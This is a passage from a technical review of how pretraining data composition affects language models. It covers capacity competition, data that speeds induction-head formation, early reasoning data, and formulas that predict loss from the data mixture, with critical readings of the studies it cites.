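Here r is the biographies' share of the training tokens and C is the model's capacity. The gain b is how much the loss on biographies falls when the model uses one more unit of capacity for them. It stays constant because every fact takes up about the same space and learning one doesn't help the model learn the others. The gain w(C) is how much the last unit of capacity lowers the loss on web text when the model uses all its capacity for web text. It shrinks as C grows because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns.

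If the loss on web text contains a term A/C^α, as in the Chinchilla formula, then w(C) = αA/C^(α+1). The critical share r* follows from setting the two sides equal:

r*/(1 − r*) = αA / (b × C^(α+1))

The critical share therefore falls steeply as the model grows, and when the share is small, it follows a power law in model size. Gu and colleagues also found a power law in their experiments. The next table uses invented numbers, with α set to 0.5, the biographies taking up 20 units of capacity in total, and the other constants chosen so that the critical share is 10 per cent for a model with 100 units.

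| Capacity | Share below which the model learns no biographies | Share above which it learns all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 10% | 13.4% |
| 200 units | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| 400 units | 1.4% | 1.5% |

At a fixed share of 5 per cent, a model with 160 units would learn none of the biographies, and one with 185 units would learn them all. The condition does not depend on the number of training tokens, so longer training can fail to help. A real model only approximates this ideal packing, so its threshold should be less sharp.

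The same competition occurs with tasks other than memorizing facts. *Why Larger Models Learn More* describes experiments with a synthetic mixture of tasks, in which smaller models used their neurons for the frequent or simple tasks. It also argues that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training text.

A removal experiment would be misleading below the critical share. If the model has learned nothing from a domain, removing that domain doesn't hurt performance and slightly increasing its share doesn't help. The domain therefore looks worthless, even though doubling its share might let the model learn thousands of facts. Some formulas for predicting loss from the mixture include this competition for capacity, which is one reason a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one.

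Biographies of invented people are an extreme case, however, because no other text in the corpus teaches their facts. A domain that overlaps with the rest of the mixture may help at a much lower share. When Huang and colleagues mixed worked solutions with mathematical web pages, the loss on GSM8K answers fell from 1.785 to 1.613 with a 10 per cent share of solutions, and only to 1.608 with 20 per cent. If there is a critical share for this data, it must be below 10 per cent.

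### Data that speeds up in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt, without a change to its parameters. For example, a model that sees three English words, each followed by its French translation, may translate a fourth. Researchers can trace this ability to data better than they can most other emergent abilities. They understand part of its mechanism, and that part forms early in training, even in very small models.

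In 2022, Chan and colleagues studied the origins of in-context learning by training small transformers (the networks behind most language models) on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. The models learned to use labels from earlier in the sequence when the data was "bursty", with the same character appearing several times close together, and when there were many rare characters. Text has both properties. For example, a surname may be missing from nearly every document in a corpus and then occur twenty times in one. The experiments identified statistical properties that help, but because the data was artificial, they could not show which documents matter in a real corpus.

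In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for those documents by tracing induction heads. An attention head is a model component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that uses this information to continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the induction head makes "Dalloway" more probable as the next word.

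Chen and colleagues changed the usual influence function in two ways. They replaced the loss on the query with a measure f of how well the head does its job, and they restricted the calculation to the head's own parameters:

influence of z on the head = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here z is a training sample, and the gradients ∇ and the Hessian H cover only the head's parameters. A positive value means giving z more weight should strengthen the head. The researchers used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian and scored every sample from the part of training when the heads form.

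They then tested the scores by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, using the original document order and random seeds. In some runs they prevented the model from learning from the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total. In others they added extra copies of these samples. Blocking the samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Blocking or duplicating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Few studies of influence scores in pretraining test them this directly.

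The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML files, LaTeX, code, database records and strings of meaningless characters such as "AczgAczg". The top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. A filter for readable prose would remove some of this text, even though training on it teaches the model to copy from earlier in the text.

The heads' scores rose suddenly, but influential samples were spread evenly through training, with no burst just before the rise. When Chen and colleagues inserted influential samples from earlier or later in training into the period when the heads form, these samples worked better than random ones. The heads continued to develop even when the model learned from only 5 per cent of the samples in that period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model gradually accumulates what it needs, and that repetitive text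 makes the heads form sooner.

The models also finished with similar induction scores whether the researchers blocked or duplicated the influential samples. The data therefore affected when the heads formed much more than how strong they became. Someone who compared only the finished models would conclude that the samples hardly mattered.

Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss around the 500th. The more a model benefits from the preceding text, the further this difference falls below zero. In-context learning improved when they duplicated the samples that strengthen induction heads, and got worse when they blocked those samples. This is direct evidence that the data affects in-context learning, but weaker evidence that it does so through induction heads, because repetitive text could also help a model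 use long contexts in other ways. The measure is also quite different from testing whether a model can learn to translate from three examples.

Finally, they had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples from the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores in all four models, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. Text based on the largest model's own influential samples raised its score only to 0.521. Small models can therefore help researchers choose data for larger ones, for this mechanism. Chen and colleagues also ranked training samples for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models, so the effect of changing the data at that scale is unknown.

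### Reasoning data in pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers often save worked reasoning for mid-training or post-training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested whether it does more good if a model sees some of it from the start. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One model used only a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For each of the others, 20 per cent of the tokens came from a reasoning dataset:

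- a large, diverse set of 336 billion tokens, with questions and answers of uneven quality in mathematics, code, science and other subjects
- a small, curated set of 1.2 million examples with long chains of reasoning, mostly in mathematics
- both sets combined

They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning examples. The table shows average scores before and after fine-tuning on the curated set. The second group of tests was harder, so the lower scores do not mean the models got worse.

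| Reasoning data in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, curated | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that diversity matters most in pretraining, where it brings an average gain of 11 percentage points, and that quality matters most in fine-tuning, where it brings 15 points. The 11-point gain is the gap between the model with the large, diverse set and the one without reasoning data (64.1 against 52.7).

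The second figure seems to measure the benefit of reasoning data in pretraining, not the effect of quality in fine-tuning. When all four models were fine-tuned on the curated set, the three with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0, which is 15.1 points more than the one without it. Comparing the same three models after fine-tuning on different sets measures the effect of fine-tuning quality. They averaged 31.5 with the diverse set and 31.2 with the combined one, so the curated set was better by about 13.5 points. This still supports the conclusion about quality, though the effect is slightly smaller.

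The pretraining evidence for diversity doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effects of size and repetition. The 1.2 million curated examples had to fill a fifth of the training tokens, or 200 billion, which is about 167,000 tokens per example. The model must have seen each example many times, while the diverse set was large enough to fill its share without repetition. The experiment shows that a large, diverse set is a better way to fill 200 billion tokens, but the curated set might have done better at a lower share.

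#### Whether fine-tuning can make up the difference

The advantage of early reasoning data persisted through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, after which the model pretrained with both sets averaged 56.7 and the one without reasoning data averaged 37.9. Some of this gap may come from unusually poor results for the model without reasoning data. Its average on MMLU and a harder version of the same test fell from 47.1 before fine-tuning to 38.9 after both stages, although the testing procedure may also have changed.

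Akter and colleagues also gave the model without early reasoning data twice as much fine-tuning. It scored 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest model with early reasoning data. They take this as proof that a model can't catch up later. However, the models with early reasoning data had trained on 200 billion more tokens of it, and the experiment did not give the other model the same total, so the result shows only that doubling the fine-tuning was not enough.

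*Physics of Language Models* (2026) concludes that fine-tuning the whole model could add missing retrieval and reasoning skills only if it lasted about as long as pretraining, which would make it effectively more pretraining. The paper recommends mixing examples that require retrieval or several steps of reasoning into the rest of the data from an early stage.

#### A benefit that appeared after fine-tuning

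Adding the curated set to the diverse one did not change the average score after pretraining (64.1 with or without it). After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on both sets scored 4.3 points higher than the model pretrained on the diverse set alone. Akter and colleagues describe this as a latent effect of high-quality data that fine-tuning brings out.

The benefit was partly visible before fine-tuning. The model with both sets was already 2.7 points better at code, but it was 3.2 points worse at mathematics, and neither difference was visible in the average. After fine-tuning, it led by 7.0 points in code and 3.9 in mathematics. Another explanation is that it had already seen the fine-tuning examples, because the researchers fine-tuned on the same curated set they had added to pretraining. Fine-tuning on a different curated set would show whether the early data had taught the model something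 more general.

### Early and late data

Akter and colleagues mixed in reasoning data throughout pretraining, so their experiment does not show whether the timing of this data matters. Huang and colleagues tested this with their 150-million-parameter model. Worked solutions made up 20 per cent of all training tokens in every run, but in some runs the model first trained only on mathematical web pages.

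| Point at which worked solutions started | Their share from then on | Loss on GSM8K answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20% | 1.744 |
| After 20% of training | 25% | 1.754 |
| After 40% | 33% | 1.771 |
| After 60% | 50% | 1.853 |
| After 80% | 100% | 2.411 |

Later starts were always worse, but a delay of up to 40 per cent of training made very little difference. Timing only partly explains the poor result in the last row, because that model finished its training on worked solutions alone. A separate run that used only worked solutions from the start had a loss of 7.513, so a model of this size evidently needs ordinary mathematical text alongside them. The results are therefore compatible with Olmo 3's mid-training, which added reasoning data late but kept plenty of other text in the mixture.

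Training on specialized text first can also do harm. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes experiments with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters that spent the first half of their training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. Models that started with anything other than English were worse at learning English text later. In the DeepSeek experiment, training on code first helped a 1.3-billion-parameter model learn mathematics, but that experiment measured a different ability, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Code may prepare a model for written mathematical solutions and still use capacity that it needs for ordinary English. Mixing reasoning data into general text from the start, as Akter and Huang did, avoids spending half of training on one kind of text.

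### Why one final score can miss a delayed effect

A benchmark score measures what a model can do at one moment. Data may also change how quickly the model learns from later training, but this doesn't affect the score until that training has happened. A developer who chooses a pretraining mixture by testing base models would miss any such benefit. To detect it, researchers have to fine-tune each model in the same way and test it before, during and afterwards. They also need a separate score for each ability, since a gain in code can cancel a loss in mathematics in a combined score.

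The length of the later training can also reverse a result. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied fine-tuning on answers that two large models had written to 12,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, they picked either the answer to which the smaller model being trained assigned the highest probability or the one to which it assigned the lowest. The model might have written something close to the probable answer itself, but it may learn something new from the improbable one. They compared the two choices on ten tests after one epoch (one pass through the data) and again after five.

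| Model being trained | Tests won after one epoch, probable–improbable | Tests won after five epochs, probable–improbable |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10–0 | 9–0, with one tie |
| 3B | 10–0 | 10–0 |
| 4B | 10–0 | 6–3, with one tie |
| 7B | 8–0, with two ties | 3–6, with one tie |
| 8B | 9–1 | 1–9 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that smaller models lack the capacity to learn from answers very different from their own, but that larger models can learn from them given enough time. When trained on improbable answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model sometimes just repeated the question or a wrong result.

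The reversal is clearest in the 8-billion-parameter model, but some of the margins there were tiny, such as 65.48 against 65.19 on a test of olympiad problems. Each figure is also the best of several checkpoints (20 for the longer training), which favours lucky results. The models differed in size but also came from different generations of the Qwen family, and the 7-billion-parameter one specialized in mathematics. The answers may also differ in style. A Qwen model wrote some of them and Google's Gemma wrote the others, and the Qwen answers are probably more similar to what another Qwen model would write.

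These results show that the length of an experiment can change which fine-tuning answers look best. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a researcher who stopped after one epoch would have chosen the answers that did worse on nine of the ten tests after five epochs. Because the results concern fine-tuning, they do not show that large models need more difficult text in pretraining.

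## Formulas that predict loss from the data mixture

Most experiments described so far compared only a handful of mixtures, which is rarely enough to find the best one. With seven domains and shares set in steps of 10 per cent, there are 8,008 possible mixtures. Researchers have therefore trained small models on a few mixtures and looked for formulas that use the results to predict the loss for any mixture.

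Let h₁, h₂, …, h_K be the shares of K training domains. None is negative, and they sum to one. For a model trained on this mixture, L_i(h) is the loss on new text from target domain i. A developer gives each target a weight w_i for its importance and looks for the shares that minimise the weighted loss:

w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h) + …

The targets can be the training domains themselves or something else, such as a set of questions with good answers. Measuring L_i(h) takes a complete training run, so a useful formula must predict it accurately for untried mixtures and, if possible, for models larger than those in the experiments.

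### An exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with models of 70 and 160 million parameters, trained on GitHub code and web pages in five different proportions. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on each domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's share rose. For more than two domains, they proposed:

L_i(h) = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 h₁ + t_i2 h₂ + … + t_iK h_K)

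- c_i is the part of the loss on target i that no change of mixture can remove.
- k_i sets the size of the part that the mixture does affect.
- t_ij is the effect of training domain j on target i. The more negative it is, the more domain j helps.

Most scaling laws are power laws, but Ye and colleagues used exponentials. A power law predicts infinite loss on a domain that is missing from the training mixture, whereas a model can predict text from that domain tolerably well using what it learned from other domains.

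They fitted the formula to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages and checked it on eight others. The average error was 0.037 nats for code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest loss would give errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105. A formula with a separate exponential for each domain did slightly better on code and web pages, but it needed more coefficients.

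Ye and colleagues also fitted the law to five broad groups of text from the Pile. Most groups had little effect on one another, but dialogue seemed to help with internet text, while code and mathematics seemed to harm prose. Only the differences between a target's coefficients matter, because the shares sum to one and adding the same number to every t leaves the predictions unchanged if k_i is rescaled to match. A positive t for code therefore shows that code is worse for prose than some other text in the mixture, but doesn't establish whether code is harmful in itself.

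### The best split of two domains

Suppose domains A and B each have c = 2.0 and k = 1.0, with t = −1.5 for the domain's own share and t = 0 for the other domain's share. The loss on A is then 2 + e^(−1.5h), where h is A's share.

| Share of A | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.86 | 2.26 | 2.56 |
| 30% | 2.64 | 2.35 | 2.49 |
| 50% | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 2.26 | 2.86 | 2.56 |

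Raising A's share from 10 to 50 per cent lowers its loss by 0.39, but raising it from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the loss by only 0.21. At the best split, moving a little text from one domain to the other lowers one domain's loss by as much as it raises the other's. This gives e^(−1.5h) = e^(−1.5(1−h)), so A's share, h, is 50 per cent.

If A is twice as important as B, the best share for A is 1/2 + (ln 2)/3, or 73 per cent, which is more than A's two-thirds share of the total weight. If A is more than 4.5 times as important, the best share for B under the formula is zero.

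A's best share also changes if B's text helps with A. With t = −0.5 for the effect of B on A and equal importance, it falls to 24 per cent, because text from B now lowers both losses. The average loss there is 2.40, compared with 2.42 for an even split. Losses change slowly near the best mixture, so a formula has to be very accurate to distinguish the best mixture from a good one, but a small mistake also raises the loss only slightly.

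### Adding model size and token count

The exponential law applies to one model size and one number of training tokens. To choose a mixture for a larger run, Ye and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on 30 billion tokens of each of 20 mixtures. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss to 100 billion tokens with one power law and to 1 billion parameters with another. They then fitted the exponential law to the 20 predicted losses. The coefficients are fitted again for each target scale, so the best mixture can change with scale even though the formula contains neither model size nor token count.

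A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting mixture of text from RedPajama, an open corpus, matched the final loss of the default mixture after 73 per cent of the training steps. Ye and colleagues estimate that the default mixture would have needed 48 per cent more steps to match the new mixture's final loss. However, the small runs took about five times as much compute as the large one, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The procedure saves compute only if the final run is much larger or developers use the mixture many times.

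Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D into the formula itself. Their additive law for the loss on one target is:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_K h_K^γ_K) + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a constant that does not depend on the mixture. C_i measures how much training domain i helps with the target, and γ_i controls how quickly the benefit of a larger share diminishes. The last two terms come from the Chinchilla formula, and A, α, B and β are the same for every mixture. Since the term with the shares contains neither N nor D, the best mixture is the same at every scale.

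Their joint law also makes A and B depend on the mixture:

A(h) = (u₁h₁ + … + u_K h_K)^p and B(h) = (v₁h₁ + … + v_K h_K)^q

The coefficient u_i describes how much domain i adds to the loss from limited model size, and v_i describes how much it adds to the loss from limited training. The exponents p and q let these effects grow faster or slower than the domains' shares of the mixture. Under the joint law, the best mixture can change with both N and D.

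In an invented example, domain A is useful but hard to learn, and h is its share of the mixture. The mixture term is 1/(1 + h), so more of A lowers the loss that would remain after unlimited training. But more of A also increases the data term, which is 0.64(1 + h) after 10 billion tokens and 0.32(1 + h) after 100 billion. The best share of A is 25 per cent for the shorter run and 77 per cent for the longer one. Under an additive law with the same mixture term, the best share would be 100 per cent for both.

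#### Accuracy at 3 and 7 billion parameters

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the seven domains of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They used the fitted laws to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 1.39 per cent for the additive law and 1.30 per cent for the joint law. The additive law was more accurate on five of the seven domains, but its error on Wikipedia was 4.45 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for the joint law.

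An error of 1 per cent on a loss of 2.5 is 0.025 nats, about the same as the increase in loss from choosing a 30 per cent share instead of 50 per cent in the two-domain example. Errors that affect all mixtures equally would not change which mixture is chosen, but the test included too few mixtures to show how common such errors are, with only four at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion.

Training large models on the recommended mixtures is a better check. Shukor and colleagues used the additive law to find the mixture with the lowest average loss on the training domains and the one with the lowest loss on OpenHermes, a set of instructions with good responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of each and compared these models with models trained on two simple mixtures. CORE is a score that combines many language tasks.

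| Mixture | CORE | MMLU | HellaSwag | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 72 | 53 |
| Best for the training domains | 56 | 32 | 72 | 52 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 70 | 51 |
| SlimPajama's default | 52 | 25 | 71 | 53 |

The gain is largest on MMLU, where the model trained on the default mixture scored at chance. Scores on the two common-sense tests hardly changed. A formula can find a good mixture for the target developers choose, but low loss on written instructions does not represent every ability.

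The experiments show little practical benefit from letting the best mixture change with scale. For models that handle text and images, the joint law predicted that larger models would do best with more plain text, but the mixtures from the two laws performed about equally well. Shukor and colleagues therefore consider the additive law more practical. They needed about ten mixtures to fit the laws for four domains, and about twenty for six or eight domains.

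#### Scarce domains

Both laws assume that developers never run out of new text from a domain. If a law recommends tripling the share of Wikipedia, developers may have to repeat every article many times, which helps less than the law predicts. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes a formula for mixing a small target dataset, such as 1 billion tokens of German, with other text. It uses the total training budget and the amount of target text available to predict the best share of target text, which determines how often to repeat it.

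*InfoLaw* (2026) also accounts for repetition and data quality. Its formula was fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters and remained accurate up to 7 billion, where an ordinary power law predicted losses that were too low.

### Regression without a law

All these formulas assume a particular shape for the relationship between shares and loss. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, let a general-purpose regression find the shape instead. Their method has four steps:

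1. Train many very small models on random mixtures.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the shares.
3. Use it to score a very large number of simulated mixtures, and average the best 100.
4. Train the large model on that average.

RegMix trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, using 17 domains of the Pile. It aimed to predict the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's web pages, because that loss tracked benchmark scores better than the loss on any other domain, including Wikipedia. It used two regressions, a linear one and LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and can therefore represent curves and interactions between domains.

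RegMix ranks mixtures rather than predicting a large model's loss. It assumes that the ranking stays the same at all scales, so its recommended mixture cannot change with scale. To test this, Liu and colleagues used the regressions to rank 64 new mixtures and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each for 25 billion tokens. The rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for linear regression. Part of this success may be easy to achieve, because mixtures with more web pages usually give a lower loss on web pages. Ye and colleagues found less stable rankings when they compared 20 mixtures across several smaller model sizes.

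The next table compares 1-billion-parameter models on 14 benchmarks. DoReMi is an earlier method that gives more weight to domains where a small model has a higher loss than a reference model.

| Mixture | Average score | HellaSwag | Operations needed to find the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile's original shares | 45.1 | 37.4 | None |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 43.4 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Web pages only | 46.8 | 44.1 | None |
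| RegMix | 47.3 | 44.2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

RegMix matched or beat DoReMi with a tenth of the compute, and training its small models took about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model. But most of its gain over the original mixture came from using more web pages, and training on web pages alone would have done nearly as well without any search. The benchmarks also leave out code and mathematics, where a model trained only on web pages might do badly.

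Liu and colleagues argue that mixtures are too complex for simple scaling laws. They plotted the loss on each domain against that domain's share of the mixture and found a clear power law for a collection of mathematics exercises but not for most other domains. This is a good argument against laws that use only a domain's own share, but not against the exponential or additive law, which use the shares of all domains.

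*Data Mixture Optimization* also avoids a fixed formula. Its method uses earlier results to choose the mixture, model size and training length of each new experiment, weighing what the experiment is likely to reveal against the compute it would use. The paper also provides a simulator, built from 472 pretraining runs, to make such methods easier to compare.

### Skills that compete for capacity

Dai and Zheng tried to explain why the loss depends on the mixture, and to derive a formula from the explanation. They started from the quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 to explain ordinary scaling laws. It treats knowledge as a very long list of separate skills, or "quanta", sorted from the most to the least common. The frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−α), with α greater than 1. A model with capacity N learns the N most common skills, and every skill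 it lacks adds an error of c whenever the text calls for it. The loss is c times the total frequency of the missing skills:

L(N) ≈ c N^(−(α−1))

If α is 1.3, a model with ten times the capacity has half the loss. Each skill appears suddenly, but the total loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

#### A shared head and separate tails

Dai and Zheng assume that all domains share the most common skills, such as basic grammar and logic, which they call the shared head. Each domain also has its own tail of rarer skills. A large enough model learns the whole head and divides its remaining capacity among the tails.

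If the model learns the x_i most common skills of domain i, training divides the capacity so as to minimise:

h₁c₁x₁^(−b₁) + … + h_K c_K x_K^(−b_K)

Here c_i is the error from missing skills in domain i, and b_i is α_i − 1, which determines how quickly that error falls as the model learns more of those skills. Each skill in the head counts only once towards the total capacity. Gu and colleagues used the same kind of competition for capacity to explain why models ignore biographies when they make up a small share of the training data.

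In a simplified example with no shared head, two domains have c = 10 and b = 1, and the capacity is 100 skills. The best division gives each domain capacity in proportion to the square root of its share.

| Share of A | Skills learned, A and B | Error from missing skills, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 and 50 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| 80% | 67 and 33 | 0.15 and 0.30 |

Adding text from A makes the model worse at B, even if the amount of text from B stays the same, because A's skills take up capacity that B's skills used before.

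#### Noise that falls with exposure

In practice, the best mixture shares h are often quite different from the target weights w, which describe how much the developer cares about each part of the loss. A formula that includes only competition for capacity wrongly predicts that the two are always equal. Under such a formula, training divides capacity to minimise the loss weighted by h, so the best way to minimise the loss weighted by w is to set h = w.

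Dai and Zheng therefore added a term for skills that the model has room for but has not yet seen often enough to learn accurately. They derived it from a linear regression trained on each example once, in which separate patterns of variation in the data correspond to skills. The full formula is:

L_i(h) = c_i x_i^(−b_i) + A_i(Dh_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

Dh_i is the amount of training text from domain i, A_i is the size of the domain's noise, and a_i determines how quickly the noise falls as the amount of text grows. E_i is the loss that neither capacity nor data can remove. The new term raises the best share of the mixture for domains that are hard to learn. For example, if noise were the only term, and two equally important domains both had a = 0.5 but A was twice as large for the first, the first domain's best share would be 61 per cent.

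The best mixture therefore changes with scale. When D is very large, the noise almost disappears and the best shares approach the target weights. When N grows but D does not, noise makes up more of the remaining loss, so hard-to-learn domains should get more text.

The weakest assumption is that domains share no tail skills. A page that explains mathematics with code may teach skills that belong to both domains, but the formula has no term for training on one domain helping another, as the exponential law does with t_ij. Dai and Zheng argue that shared skills matter less to the choice of mixture, because the model keeps seeing them whichever domain it trains on. In a test with artificial data, the formula stayed accurate even when the domains shared up to 40 per cent of their tail skills. But the data satisfied the theory's other assumptions, so the test is only weak evidence about real text.

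### Comparing the formulas

Dai and Zheng compared their formulas with earlier ones on the 64 large models from the RegMix study. They fitted each formula to some of the models and used it to predict the other models' losses on 17 domains. BiMix, a simpler law, predicts the loss on a domain from that domain's share of the mixture and the total number of tokens.

| Formula | Coefficients | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error (nats) |
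|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and noise | 85 | 1.53% | 0.034 |
| Capacity only | 51 | 2.06% | 0.051 |
| Additive law | 595 | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| BiMix | 34 | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| RegMix | 289 | 6.48% | 0.136 |
| Exponential law | 323 | 6.99% | 0.059 |

The relative errors of BiMix and the exponential law may be swapped in the table. Dividing a formula's absolute error by its relative error should give a typical loss. The result is 2.1 to 2.5 nats for the other four formulas, but 4.9 for BiMix and 0.8 for the exponential law. Swapping the two relative errors would give about 2.0 for both. The exponential law's true relative error may therefore be about 3 per cent.

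The comparison also favours formulas with few coefficients. The additive law has 35 coefficients for each of the 17 losses, all fitted to fewer than 64 models, and RegMix was designed for hundreds of small runs. The formula with noise predicts an infinite loss for a domain with no share of the mixture, so Dai and Zheng excluded such cases, which may be some of the hardest to predict, for this formula and others like it. The results are good evidence that the theory makes efficient use of a few dozen runs, but weaker evidence that it would still be ahead with more.

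Finding good mixtures is the more useful test of the formula. For models of 122, 200 and 310 million parameters, the formula with noise led to a lower average perplexity than equal shares or any earlier formula did. It also led to a lower loss on the Pile's web pages than the additive law did.

Dai and Zheng then tried to predict the best mixture for larger runs:

- From runs with 200 million parameters and 8 billion tokens, they predicted a mixture of four domains for 700 million parameters and 16 billion tokens. It beat both the best mixture for the smaller scale and the additive law's recommendation.
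- From runs with 122 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, they predicted a mixture of seven domains for 1 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. It beat the best mixture for the smaller scale and tied with the additive law's recommendation.

The tie is still a good result, because the additive law's mixture came from much larger experiments, which used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Together the two tests support the idea that the best mixture changes predictably with scale. But the increase in size was only three- to eightfold, which is small compared with the gap between such experiments and a commercial model.

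### Why equal shares are hard to beat

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Aioli* that none of the methods they tested reliably beat equal shares of each domain, which require no experiments. The methods included Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE, which adjust the shares while a model trains, using its losses or gradients, and grid search, which tries ten mixtures and keeps the best. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of SlimPajama's domains and measured the average perplexity over the domains in each combination.

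| Method | Extra training runs | Combinations on which it beat equal shares | Best and worst change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.65 and +0.49 |
| Exponential law | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.64 and +1.64 |
| Skill-It | One per domain | 5 of 6 | −0.73 and +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | −0.39 and +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.68 and +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.44 and −0.20 |

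They concluded that the formulas have the right form but the wrong coefficients. When they fitted the exponential law to full sweeps of mixtures, it explained 99 per cent of the variation in loss. The methods that adjust shares during training all assume, in effect, that the next change in loss is a linear function of the current shares, and this also fitted well. But each method sets the coefficients by a shortcut. DoReMi, for example, ignores the effect of one domain on another. The closer a method's coefficients were to the best-fitting ones, the more it tended to outperform an equal mixture of domains, although this closeness explained only about half the variation in the results.

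Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted the exponential law to real training runs, so it had a different problem. It did worst on the combination of all seven domains, where they had only ten runs to fit nine coefficients for each loss, one of them redundant. This agrees with Shukor and colleagues' finding that six or eight domains need about twenty mixtures.

Shorter trial runs gave much worse results. When the trial runs together were limited to half the length of the final run, the exponential law's mixture gave a perplexity of 37.7 on the seven domains, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. The test apparently skipped the step in which Ye and colleagues extrapolate the losses to the full length of training.

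Aioli, the method that Chen, Hu and colleagues proposed in response, estimates the coefficients during the final run. At the start of each stage, it briefly trains on several mixtures, each dominated by one domain, and records how every loss changes. It then raises the shares of the domains that lowered the losses most. Its advantage is that it doesn't fail badly. It beat equal shares every time, but its perplexity was only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent lower, and other methods gained more on some combinations.

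The choice of target also helps to explain why equal shares did so well. The target weighted all the domains in a combination equally, and in the two-domain example above, equal shares are optimal. More generally, Dai and Zheng's theory implies that if domains only compete for capacity, the best shares equal the target weights. A formula can then improve on equal shares only by accounting for noise and for help between domains, which are both hard to estimate. A formula can help developers more when the target differs from the training domains, as with OpenHermes.

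Later results partly answer the criticism. Both of Shukor and colleagues' optimised mixtures beat equal shares on CORE at 7 billion parameters, and Dai and Zheng's mixtures beat equal shares in each of three tests. Shukor and colleagues used many more runs than Chen, Hu and colleagues allowed, and Dai and Zheng used a formula with fewer coefficients. Both approaches make the coefficient estimates more reliable. But each team tested its own method on domains and targets it chose itself. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of standard tests among the field's main problems, along with mixtures that do not transfer well to other data, models or objectives. It still recommends equal shares, or shares in proportion to the text available, as baselines.

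The largest test so far comes from Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. Their formula also starts from competition for capacity, but it lets each dataset contribute to several hidden groups of skills, so domains can overlap:

L = C + Σ K_i / (s_i^α_i M^β_i)

M is the size of the model, and s_i is skill group i's share of the mixture. C is a constant, K_i scales the loss from group i, and α_i and β_i determine how quickly that loss falls with more text and a larger model, respectively. If β_i differs between groups, the best mixture changes with model size. In the experiments, going from a small to a large model reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For general knowledge the ratio was 4.3, which suggests that a larger model does not benefit all domains equally.

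Li and colleagues fitted the law to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose a mid-training mixture for one with 55 billion, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. They report that their search used half as much compute as earlier methods and led to benchmark scores up to 3 per cent higher. They used the smallest and largest models within their compute budget for most of their trial runs, since this gave more accurate extrapolations than spreading the runs evenly over all sizes.

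## Whether data composition improves scaling-law estimates

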